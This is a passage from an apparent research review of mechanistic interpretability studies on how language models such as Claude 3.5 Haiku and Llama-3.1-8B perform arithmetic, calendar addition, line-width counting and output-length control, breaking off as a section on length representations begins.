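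Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the lookup feature in the citation. This had little direct effect on the output but weakened later sum features enough to change the predicted year. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9+9=18. This is better evidence for separate lookup-table entries than the suppression experiments on 36+59, where one of the wrong answers did not fit the simple prediction. But the replacement was tested on only one citation, and for the two tables the only evidence is that the feature is active in the right place. Lindsey and colleagues also don't know how Haiku recognises that a passage calls for addition, or how it picks the numbers.

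### Using a result without writing it

To solve (4 + 5) * 3, a model needs to know that the addition comes first, but it should not give the intermediate result, 9, as its answer. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) tests knowledge of the order of operations separately, by asking models to identify the first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 without calculating it. The five open models in the study were generally accurate on its tasks.

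Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, which it correctly completed with 27. In the attribution graph, the features for 4+5 have two competing effects. By default, they raise the score of 9 as the next token. If other features indicate that the expression has another step, the 4+5 features also activate later features that use 9 as an input to the multiplication. The same lookup entry can therefore provide either a final answer or an intermediate one, depending on the type of expression.

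Lindsey and colleagues say this graph suggests a general strategy. It is also relevant to sums of three numbers, because Haiku seems to compute the intermediate result, at least for this one expression. Experiments on Llama-3-8B could not determine whether that model adds two of the numbers before the third.

### Months, weekdays and hours

Llama-3.1-8B can answer "What month is six months after August?" without written steps. Feucht and colleagues found that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, with December next to January, and could in principle move six steps around that circle instead. In its shorter account of this work, Goodfire suggests that training encourages a network to reuse its addition machinery in this way because it has a limited number of parameters for all its tasks.

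The model's errors fit this explanation. It answered 100% of questions correctly when the answer fell in the same year, 68% when the count passed December once, and 31% when it passed December twice. On a circle, going from November to February should be no harder than going from March to June. Accuracy also fell for weekdays and hours when the count ran past the end of the cycle.

Feucht and colleagues then used probes to look for the month circle inside the model. They found it at the position of the word "August". At the last position, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although information about the answer was already available there after layer 18.

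The researchers searched for patchable directions, as they had with plain sums, and found the addition in the same layer-18 MLP. Just before this MLP, they could change either the starting month or the number of months to add. Right after it, changing the starting month worked far less often, while changing the answer worked almost every time. The pattern was the same for weekdays and hours.

Makelov and colleagues showed that a search for effective directions can find ones the model does not normally use. The next experiment is less open to that objection because it moved information between tasks after a separate search on each. For example, the researchers patched the state from 6+8= into a question about months, which should make the model answer "February". The model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar and clock tasks. On months, it did so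 about as often as it answers such questions correctly without patching.

They also patched in the opposite direction. Information from "six months after August" made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14. Across the months questions, the model never answered with a month, and the patch worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. All the circles the researchers identified have periods that divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on each.

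The reverse patch also showed that the model distinguishes sums that lead to the same month. March can come from a sum of 3 or 15, and the patch produced different numbers in the two cases. When the patch came from a question the model had answered wrongly, it still produced the correct sum (30 for "twenty months after October") in 63% of interventions. Many of the errors therefore seem to come from the last step, converting the sum back to a month.

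The 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B needs for plain sums also matter for these tasks. The table shows accuracy on questions that add at most one full cycle, after changes to the layer 18 MLP.

| Task | No change | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
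| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Accuracy remained well above chance without these neurons, so other parts of the model must contribute. The results also depended on the wording. When the question was about a flight arriving in a given number of hours, accuracy was 39.5% with the MLP unchanged, 23.0% without the 28 neurons and 20.3% with only those neurons. For that wording, the rest of the layer mattered at least as much as these 28 neurons.

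Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on plain sums and used them to steer the calendar questions. For "four months after March", they moved the state from a sum of 7 towards 6, which should change the answer from July to June. The steering worked well on average, and for most targets with "seven months after January", but it largely failed with "three months after January". The steering also required the enlarged circles that weaken the steering evidence for plain sums.

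The study does not explain how the model converts 14 to February. The model can't be relying on a general ability to find remainders, because it did poorly on questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?". The researchers did not test counting backwards or finding the distance between two months. They caution that other models may not share the mechanism.

### Symbols, word problems and code

The way a problem is written can strongly affect a model's accuracy. For products below 1,000, Llama-3-8B was right 96.9% of the time when the problem was in Python code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in a word problem. Naganna and colleagues investigated whether models use different neurons for different formats. In the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, they ranked the MLP neurons at the last position by their effect on the answer, separately for each format.

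In Llama-3-8B, linear probes first recovered the answer with 50% accuracy at layer 19 in all three formats. Each of the two smaller models also reached 50% at the same layer in every format. The formats' lists of important neurons overlapped most when they included the top 50 to 100 in each layer. Longer lists overlapped less, so the formats share a core of influential neurons and differ more in the less influential ones.

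The researchers tested the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B by setting all the other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards to their average values. They measured the right answer's score relative to the highest score of any token. A model can do well on this measure and still give a wrong answer. For addition and subtraction, about 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to keep nearly all of the relative score. Multiplication and division needed more. The score fell quickly when the shared neurons were removed, whereas removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

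Copying the shared neurons' activity from a format where the model succeeded into one where it failed corrected nearly all errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. In division, it corrected about 90% when the activity came from a word problem, but the results were less consistent when it came from code. Copying random neurons' activity corrected almost nothing. Some of the copied neurons come after layer 19, where the answer is already readable, so the experiment is better evidence that the formats share neurons that can deliver an answer than that they share the calculation.

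The neurons' labels raise a similar doubt. Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons by the heuristic types that Nikankin and colleagues described, such as range and remainder. For addition, 75 to 81% of the labels in each format concern the answer, and a neuron that promotes answers near 95, for example, is useful however the question is phrased. Most of the other labels concern the numbers being added.

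The shared neurons also don't behave identically in every format. Only 30.6% had exactly the same labels in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. Most of the other neurons had partly matching labels. On average, any two formats shared 75% of their combined labels.

These results are compatible with the failure of Mamidanna and colleagues' two-layer attention route on stories and Python code. That route leaves out most of the earlier exchange of information between tokens, while Naganna and colleagues left attention and the early layers unchanged. Both results make sense if the model needs different early processing to work out what to add, then passes the numbers to many of the same late neurons.

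The calendar questions fit this too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the starting day or month seems to reach the last position only around layer 18, whereas Llama-3-8B can compute a plain sum without attention after layer 16. When Haiku completes a citation, the early work includes retrieving when the journal began.

### Which findings recur across models

Findings about how models represent numbers are the most widely replicated. *Convergent Evolution* reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of GPT-2, Llama 3 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. The same peaks appear in Mamba and Kimi-Linear, which are not standard transformers. Probes provide better evidence than peaks, and they recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, even for numbers that span several tokens.

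The training algorithm and architecture still affect how well probes can read the last digit. In small transformers trained on the same text, probes scored 85 out of 100 with one training algorithm and 72 with another. Probes on two modern recurrent designs scored between 70 and 80. Probes on the older LSTM scored at chance until the researchers added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as in a transformer.

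Evidence about the calculation itself comes from fewer models:

| Finding | Models | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention brings the numbers to the last position, where MLPs add them | GPT-J, Pythia, several Llama models; partly GPT-NeoX-20B | patching and ablation |
| Heuristic neurons | Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B | ablation |
| Helix for the numbers being added | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | patching |
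| Carry errors near whole numbers | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B | answers and probes |
| Lookup features reused in ordinary text | Claude 3.5 Haiku | attribution graphs and feature swaps |
| Months, weekdays and hours added as numbers | Llama-3.1-8B | patching and ablation |

Llama 3 models appear so often partly because of their tokenizer. Researchers prefer answers that fit in one token because they can then study the whole calculation at one position. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for its arithmetic experiments because the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B split most two- and three-digit numbers. Naganna and colleagues chose their three Llama models for the same reason.

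This makes it hard to compare model families. The evidence for heuristic neurons comes from models that produce a short answer in one pass, while Wen and colleagues found the continuous carry in models that write long answers one digit at a time. Qwen may add differently from Llama, or the researchers may have observed two parts of a similar process. Baeumel and colleagues are an exception, because they looked for digit-position circuits in both kinds of model. The lack of a units circuit in Gemma 2 9B doesn't necessarily mean that it adds differently, because a model that writes one digit at a time hardly needs the units when it writes the first digit.

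### Newer models

Detailed studies of arithmetic still rely mostly on older models. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* appeared in October 2026 but used three Qwen3 models from 2025 and two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the evidence on models released in 2026 concerns their answers. For example, Bolton and colleagues found an even-odd pattern in the multiplication errors of Qwen3.5-2B.

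Better tools exist for newer models. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, which reads the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In their tests, it recovered intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, and they demonstrate it on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The lens could show when an intermediate sum appears, but it does not by itself identify the circuit that computes that sum.

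Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The model may therefore do more calculation internally than any model whose arithmetic researchers have studied closely.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain models completely by breaking them down into understandable components and describing how these interact. According to the same update, this has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months instead. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate unwanted behaviour and the concern that a model's written reasoning will reveal less of what it is doing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at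 Google DeepMind. Full arithmetic circuits for newer models may therefore have to come from other groups, most likely working on open models whose internal states anyone can examine.

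## Keeping text within a line width

Emails, source code, court rulings and scanned articles often break their lines at a fixed width, so a language model that predicts such text also has to predict the line breaks. To do this, it has to do arithmetic on quantities that appear nowhere in its input. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out most of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

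The main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters. Its unfinished last line ends with "also called" and has 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word should be "aluminum", but it needs 10 characters, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so Haiku predicts a newline instead. The table shows the steps.

| Step | Quantity | In the example | Main components |
|---|---|---|---|
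| Count | characters since the last newline | 42 | attention heads in the first two layers |
| Width | length of earlier lines | 50 | states at the newline tokens |
| Comparison | characters remaining | 8 | boundary heads |
| Next word | characters it needs | 10 | features for the planned word |
| Decision | does the word fit? | no, so break the line | features in late layers |

The researchers removed the newlines from varied prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5, always breaking between words. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted the breaks with high probability. Much smaller models have the same skill. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Michaud and colleagues, who grouped the skills of the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and found line breaking among the 400 largest groups.

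### Counting the characters

The count starts from the lengths of individual tokens, and Haiku's starting vectors contain information about them. When the researchers averaged the vectors of all tokens with the same number of characters, from 1 to 14, the averages formed a roughly circular pattern. Features in the first layer respond to short, medium or long tokens, although some common tokens activate none of these features.

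Attention heads combine these lengths. A head computes a weighted average, whereas a character count is a total. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple construction that gets around this. Suppose a head gives each of the $j$ tokens since the last newline the same small weight $\alpha$, and gives the rest of its attention, $1-\alpha j$, to the newline. The newline contributes nothing, and a token with $\ell_i$ characters contributes a fixed vector $v$ multiplied by $\ell_i$. The head's output is then

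$$\sum_{i=1}^{j} \alpha\,\ell_i\,v = \alpha\,c\,v,$$

where $c$ is the number of characters in the line so far. With $\alpha = 1/20$, this works for lines of up to 20 tokens.

Haiku's heads also use the newline as a place for spare attention, but each gives a rougher estimate of the character count. One head in the first layer attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line. While it does, it favors counts of 5 to 20 over counts of 30 to 80, which makes sense because a line with so few tokens rarely has more than 20 characters. It then spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline, its default estimate is 40 characters, or about eight tokens of five characters each. It shifts this estimate down to between 10 and 35 if the tokens it attends to are shorter than four characters, and up if they have five or more. While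 it attends to both the newline and other tokens, it mixes the two estimates.

In general, if head $h$ attends only to the newline for the first $s_h$ tokens and can then spread its attention over $r_h$ more, its two basic estimates are

$$s_h\,\mu \quad\text{and}\quad (s_h + r_h)\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of a token, about four characters. A correction for unusually short or long tokens comes on top. A line with 42 characters usually has nine or ten tokens, so the head described above would give its default of 40. It would also give about 40 for a line twice as long, since it can't tell how far back the newline is. Other heads switch away from the newline later and cover those longer lines.

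The heads' outputs add up in the residual stream. The combined output of the five most important heads in the first layer predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Adding heads from the second layer, for a total of 11, raised this to 0.97. The second-layer heads can use both the first layer's estimate and the token lengths, and they appear to make the estimate more accurate. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention affected the count four times as much, so it omits the MLPs' smaller contribution.

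A linear probe on the full residual stream after the second layer predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Because counts range from 1 to 150, this still allows errors of several characters. Another set of probes, which chose one of the 150 possible counts, had a root mean square error of 5 characters at the same depth. In the aluminum example, an error of 2 would be enough to change the decision. The representation becomes sharper over the next two layers, and Haiku may need this precision when a word almost fits.

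### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's states in the third layer for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve, which researchers call a manifold. It looks like a helix when drawn in the first three dimensions. The success of a linear probe doesn't mean that Haiku stores the count along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similarly good linear fit for numbers in GPT-J, but that line was too imprecise for addition.

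Ten features cover the curve, each active over its own range of counts. On the word "called" in the example, two of them were active, with ranges of roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. Because the ranges overlap, the relative strength of neighbouring features can indicate a position between them. The ranges also widen as the count rises, so Haiku distinguishes small counts more finely than large ones. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is at a certain location. The curve and the features describe the same information, and states rebuilt from the ten features alone follow the curve closely.

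If a model represented character counts as points along a straight line, it would have trouble telling nearby counts apart. The points would need a minimum spacing to keep 41 and 42 distinct despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers rescale their states between steps, which removes much of this difference in length. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and point in different directions.

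The second problem is comparison. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If a count $i$ and a width $k$ were each a single number, the head could only compute something like $i \times k$. For 42 characters on a 50-character line, that is 2,100. For 30 characters on a 70-character line, it is also 2,100, although 40 characters remain instead of 8. With a circle, the same operation gives

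$$(\cos\theta i,\ \sin\theta i)\cdot(\cos\theta k,\ \sin\theta k) = \cos\big(\theta(k-i)\big),$$

which depends only on the difference between the width and the count. A model could avoid this problem by copying the width to the current position and leaving the subtraction to an MLP, so the argument explains why a curve suits attention heads and not why every model must use one.

The curve also has ripples. Ideally, the vector for 42 would be similar to those for 41 and 43 and unrelated to the one for 90. This is easy with 150 dimensions, one for each count, but Haiku uses about six. Gurnee and colleagues show what happens when the ideal arrangement has to fit into fewer dimensions. They place $N$ counts around a circle and write the desired similarity of two counts at distance $d$ as a sum of waves:

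$$f(d) = \sum_m a_m \cos\frac{2\pi m d}{N}.$$

A narrow peak at $d=0$ needs many waves, but each wave takes up two dimensions, one for its cosine and one for its sine. Five dimensions have room for only a constant and two waves. Without the other waves, the similarity drops below zero as the distance grows, then rises again before it fades. The researchers found this effect, which engineers call ringing, in Haiku's average states, the probes and the features.

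They also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same kind of ringing. The ripples can therefore come from packing many distinct values into a small space, even if no particular periods play a special role. Rippled curves are the best solution to a simplified problem, but this doesn't prove that training produced Haiku's curve for the same reason.

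### Comparing the count with the width

Haiku stores the width of a line at the newline that ends it, in features that respond to the number of characters since the previous newline. The attention heads that compute this width are partly different from those that count characters in the current line, probably because a head that normally leaves its spare attention on the last newline has to work differently when the current token is itself a newline.

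A small group of attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compares the count with the width. A boundary head's query at "called" contains the count, and its key at the earlier newline contains the width. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and an equal width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction. After the head's query and key matrices transform them, the similarity peaks at almost 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

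The head thus rotates one curve relative to the other. In the simplified case of a circle, a rotation by $\varepsilon$ characters changes the match to

$$\cos\big(\theta(k - i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

which is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. A head with an offset of 8 would attend most strongly to the newline at the end of "called", because 42 + 8 = 50. The same head would respond at 72 characters on an 80-character line, so the model doesn't need separate heads for each width.

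One head isn't enough, since its output can be the same at two different distances. The first boundary head that the researchers studied gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain. Two other heads in the same layer have different offsets, and their outputs change most where the first head's output is flat:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
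| First | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| Second | 10–20 |
| Third | 5–15 |

Each head's output moves almost along a straight line, but the three outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions, on which the numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced. Those two dimensions captured 92% of the variation related to the characters remaining, for distances below 40. Haiku has several such groups of about three heads at different layers. About a third of the way through the network, their outputs activate features that signal the approaching end of the line of text, whatever the next word is.

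### Deciding whether the next word fits

The last step combines the number of characters left on the line with the length of the planned word. In the attribution graph for the example, the most influential feature responds when the next word would go past the end of the line. It raises the score of the newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and one that signals that the end of the line is near. Haiku also has features that suppress the newline when the next word only just fits.

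Gurnee and colleagues examined the geometry of this step about 90% of the way through the network. They averaged the states for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, up to 15. The two quantities varied along nearly perpendicular directions. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, a state with $r$ characters remaining and a next token of length $\ell$ is roughly $ru + \ell v$. A later component can then compute

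$$(v-u)^\top(ru + \ell v) = \ell - r,$$

and promote a newline when the result is positive. In the example it is 10 − 8 = 2. If both quantities lay along the same direction, the state would contain only their sum, 18, which is the same for a 10-character word with 8 characters left and an 8-character word with 10 left.

On real text, a plane in a three-dimensional space separated the places that needed a newline from those that did not with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen place that needed a newline scored higher than a randomly chosen place that did not 91% of the time. The researchers used the actual next token as the planned word, so part of the error comes from cases where Haiku expected a different word. The rest comes from reducing the decision to three dimensions.

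Haiku doesn't seem to transfer the probability of every word that is too long to the newline, which would be a more thorough method. When the researchers compared Haiku's predictions at the same place in a passage with and without newlines, the probabilities of the other words were quite different, and not just reduced for the long ones. Some late features do lower the scores of long tokens in general, which helps if the planned word turns out to be wrong.

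### Testing the count

The researchers tested the count by ablation and by substituting other values. First, they deleted the count's main directions from a single early layer. Haiku's predictions got much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. Deleting random directions had no comparable effect, while deleting the two directions for the number of characters remaining gave the same pattern. Because the damage was concentrated at newlines, it is stronger evidence that these directions matter for line breaks than a general loss of accuracy would be.

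Second, they changed the count in the aluminum example. If $h$ is the state at a token, $\mu_{42}$ the average state for a count of 42 and $\mu_c$ the average for another count, they replaced $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

They did this in three neighbouring early layers, at both "called" and "also", setting the count at "also" 6 characters lower to keep the two consistent. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether Haiku broke the line. A similar substitution at the last token alone, in the two dimensions for the characters remaining, also controlled the newline.

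The researchers derived these directions from average states instead of searching for the ones with the largest effect, so Makelov and colleagues' warning about misleading directions applies less here. But the substitutions used only one passage, whereas the ablations covered the whole set of wrapped texts.

### The "@@" illusion

If the heads measure a line from the last newline, a token that draws their attention away from it should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a token by examining the counting heads on other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list changes to code, some heads that usually attend from one newline to the previous one attended to `@@` instead. These characters mark the start of a section, so it can make sense to start counting there.

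The researchers inserted `@@` into the aluminum passage without changing the line's length. The heads now attended to `@@` as well as to the newline, and Haiku no longer reliably predicted the line break, which it had originally given a probability of 0.79.

They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most reduced the newline's probability somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few, including `>>`, `}}`, `||` and `@@`, had a much larger effect. Most of these occur in code or separate pieces of text. Pairs that attracted more of the heads' attention also tended to disrupt the line break more. This is only a correlation, and symbols from code could also affect the prediction in other ways, such as by making Haiku predict code instead of prose.

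In a more direct test, Haiku compared the lengths of two pieces of text. Inserting `@@` made Haiku misjudge which one was shorter, whichever order the options came in. But when the part after `@@` was still longer than the other text, Haiku judged correctly. This would be expected if the count started again at `@@`, and it is harder to explain as a general effect of unusual symbols. The researchers call these cases "visual illusions", by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter, but they don't claim the causes are the same.

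### Line breaks in open models

Outside researchers can't examine Haiku's internal states, so replications have to use other models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same representation in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction contained a newline where the line should end. They then trained linear probes at every layer to predict the number of characters since the last newline.

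| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe ($R^2$) | Best layer | Variation captured by three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (all sizes of Gemma 3) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
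| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

Most of these models also had the curve. Their average states for successive counts formed smooth, ordered paths, which were least regular in GPT-2. In Llama and Gemma 2, as in Haiku, individual features responded to limited ranges of counts. One feature in Llama was most active near 62 characters. The 20 features that varied most with position had peaks across almost the whole line. Automatically generated labels for these features often did not reflect their connection with position.

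In Haiku, the count was readable almost immediately, whereas in the open models the best layer for reading it was never one of the first two. Three directions usually captured most of the variation in the open models, compared with six in Haiku. Some of these differences may come from the test texts, because Sinii and Balagansky used one width and Gurnee and colleagues used many.

Larger models didn't always predict more line breaks. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7% of them, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training data made the difference, which is plausible but untested. The table also shows that a readable count is not enough to predict the breaks. The count was slightly easier to read with probes in Pythia-160m than in Pythia-410m, yet Pythia-410m predicted far more of the breaks. Pythia-160m may lack a good way to compare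 the count with the width. Sinii and Balagansky did not look for boundary heads or change any internal states, so they replicated only the representation.

The curve's period may reflect the test lines the researchers chose. T-Tech found that in the first two PCA directions, the curve completed a full turn in about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, close to the 150-character width of those lines. A single turn covers the whole range, whereas number helices have periods such as 10 that repeat many times over the range of numbers. A later experiment on Llama also suggests that the period depends on the choice of lines.

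### Changing the count in Llama

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the count. They wrapped web documents at widths of up to 300 characters and measured how far the model's first predicted line break was from the right place. The average error was 13.5 characters. It was larger for wide lines and when the model had seen only a few earlier lines.

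The count was easiest to read at layer 5, as in the T-Tech replication. Deleting the three main directions of the averaged counts at that layer raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Deleting three random directions had little or no effect. This extends the ablation evidence from Haiku to an open model.

The evidence for a helix is weaker. The researchers also fitted an ideal helix, using probes for its sine, its cosine and the count itself. For counts from 20 to 150, it explained 69% of the variation in the states along these directions. Over a range extended to 300, it explained only 18%, because the path did not make a second turn. On lines within the range used to fit the helix, deleting its three directions had little effect, while deleting the three directions from the averaged counts had a large one, so the model evidently relies less on the directions in which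 a helix is easiest to read.

Todd and colleagues then trained small sets of additional weights to move the count closer to an ideal shape, without ever rewarding correct line breaks. They compared several targets:

| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The count as a single number | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
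| Ideal helix in randomly chosen directions | 10.6 |
| Correct line breaks (ordinary training) | 4.6 |

Making the count clearer almost halved the error, so the representation is closely connected with the behaviour. But a straight line worked nearly as well as a helix, which suggests that the accuracy of the count mattered more than its exact shape. Copying only the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9 characters, so most of the improvement must have come from other changes that the training caused. Copying the complete state at layer 5 reproduced the full improvement, as expected, because the training had changed only layers 0 to 5.

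### What remains unexplained

The biggest gap in the account of Haiku is how the model infers the line width from several lines. Because lines break between words, they rarely fill the whole width, so each one gives only a lower and an upper limit on it.

For example, Gurnee and colleagues show the opening of the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters. The first line ends with "our" and has 34 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "fathers", would have made the line 42 characters long, so the width must be between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters and the word after it is "a", which narrows the width to 40 or 41. A model that used only the latest line, or the average of several, would underestimate the width. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Haiku might use the longest line so far or an average that gives more weight to recent lines, but they did not test either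 idea. They did not study documents whose width changes partway through.

Haiku uses some of the information in short lines. Certain features respond to how much space was left when a line ended. If 8 characters were left, the first word of the next line must have been too long to fit, which helps Haiku predict that word.

The researchers' account of the final decision is also incomplete. The perpendicular directions represent the length of a single next token, but long words often consist of several tokens, and Haiku may consider several possible words of different lengths. The researchers write that there must be further complexity they couldn't see. They did not investigate how Haiku handles uncertainty in its count, or text that takes up no space on the page, such as the address in a link. They used features in the attribution graph to account for the choice of the word "aluminum", and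 gave no geometric explanation.

It is also unclear how widely this geometry applies. Gurnee and colleagues found similar rippled curves in Haiku for the row and column numbers of tables. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for such curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. Table columns had a nearly one-dimensional arrangement in all three models. The indentation of Python code needed two or three dimensions, and the sizes of numbers in ordinary text formed no orderly curve, although probes could partly read them. Qwen's attention heads rearranged the indentation levels much more than Gemma's did but kept them in order, as Haiku's boundary heads do with the count. The Gemma models read indentation about equally well with less rearrangement, so boundary heads like Haiku's may not be the only solution. Bassi and Tomar tested how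 their changes affected probes but did not test how those changes affected the models' output.

### Line limits and other limits

A line width limits the number of characters in each line. The count restarts at every newline, and when a line is full, the model breaks it and continues writing, so the response can have any number of lines. A limit on the whole response is usually counted in words, and the model must finish its answer within it. A model can infer a line width from the text above, while a limit on the response usually comes from an instruction.

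The two tasks may still share some components. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that respond as text approaches its target length. They first identified these "countdown heads" in a task with an explicit word limit for a sentence, then tested whether the model could also infer a length, as it must for wrapped lines.

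Their prompts contained two equally long random strings of letters and digits, followed by the start of a third. Llama normally ended the third string at about the same length. In prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, the researchers then replaced the states at the marks closing the first two strings with states from prompts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. Llama now predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The closing mark therefore holds the target length, much as a newline in Haiku holds the line width.

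The countdown heads compare this length with the current position much as the boundary heads do. Both quantities lie on curves, and the similarities between them show the same ringing. In two of the three heads, the curves match best when the position is about equal to the target length. The third head responds earlier. Probes built from the heads' outputs were also active near the ends of aligned table cells and of tweets quoted in news articles.

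This is the closest match to Haiku's boundary heads in an open model, and it partly fills the gap left by the T-Tech replication. But the comparison of the curves relies on similarities and PCA plots, and the researchers did not test wrapped prose. It is therefore still unclear whether Llama uses these particular heads to break lines.

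## Following an instruction about length

To obey the instruction "write 100 words", a model needs a representation of the target that is available while it writes. It also needs a running count of the words, rather than tokens, it has written. It then has to compare the count with the target and end the text when they match.

Haiku's boundary heads make a similar comparison when the model wraps lines. A newline can go between any two words, but an answer should end with a complete sentence. If the target is 5 words, "The capital of France is Paris" is one word too long, and cutting off the last word would remove the answer. The model has to choose a shorter sentence, such as "Paris is the French capital", before it starts writing.

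A failure in any one of these parts is enough to produce the wrong length. Finding one part in a model does not show that it has the others, and most of the research has found only a running count.

### Early networks

Researchers first looked for an internal count of output length in LSTM translation networks, which produce translations of about the right length without being instructed to. *Why Neural Translations Are the Right Length* (Shi, Knight and Yuret, 2016) found that hidden units in these networks tracked length as a group rather than individually.

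Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, added a target. They trained LSTM networks to write headlines and measured length in bytes, which for English text is about the same as characters. Their first trained method, LenEmb, gives the network the remaining length at every step. If $l_t$ is the remaining length and $b(y_t)$ the length of the word just written, then

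$$l_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ l_t - b(y_t)\big).$$

The surrounding program does the counting and subtracting, and the network only has to learn how to finish in the space left. The other method, LenInit, gives the network the target length only once. Before the first word, it multiplies a learned vector by that length and stores the result in the memory cell. The network then has to keep count itself, and Kikuchi and colleagues suggest that it could do so by subtracting a fixed amount from the cell with each word.

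Both methods produced headlines close to the requested 30, 50 or 75 bytes, while an ordinary network's headlines varied widely in length. In one example with a target of 30 bytes, LenInit's candidates were 28 to 32 bytes long, and the ordinary network's were 32 to 57. A network can therefore learn to control length when given only a target. But the evidence is limited to headline lengths, so it doesn't show that the memory cell counts down.

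### Length units in pretrained models

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for length information in models that hadn't been modified to receive a target length. They asked Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 models to shorten sentences from news articles, using three prompts. The "No-constraint" prompt didn't mention length. The "Length" prompt gave the number of tokens to delete, and the "Priming" prompt also gave the length of the original sentence and the number of tokens to keep.

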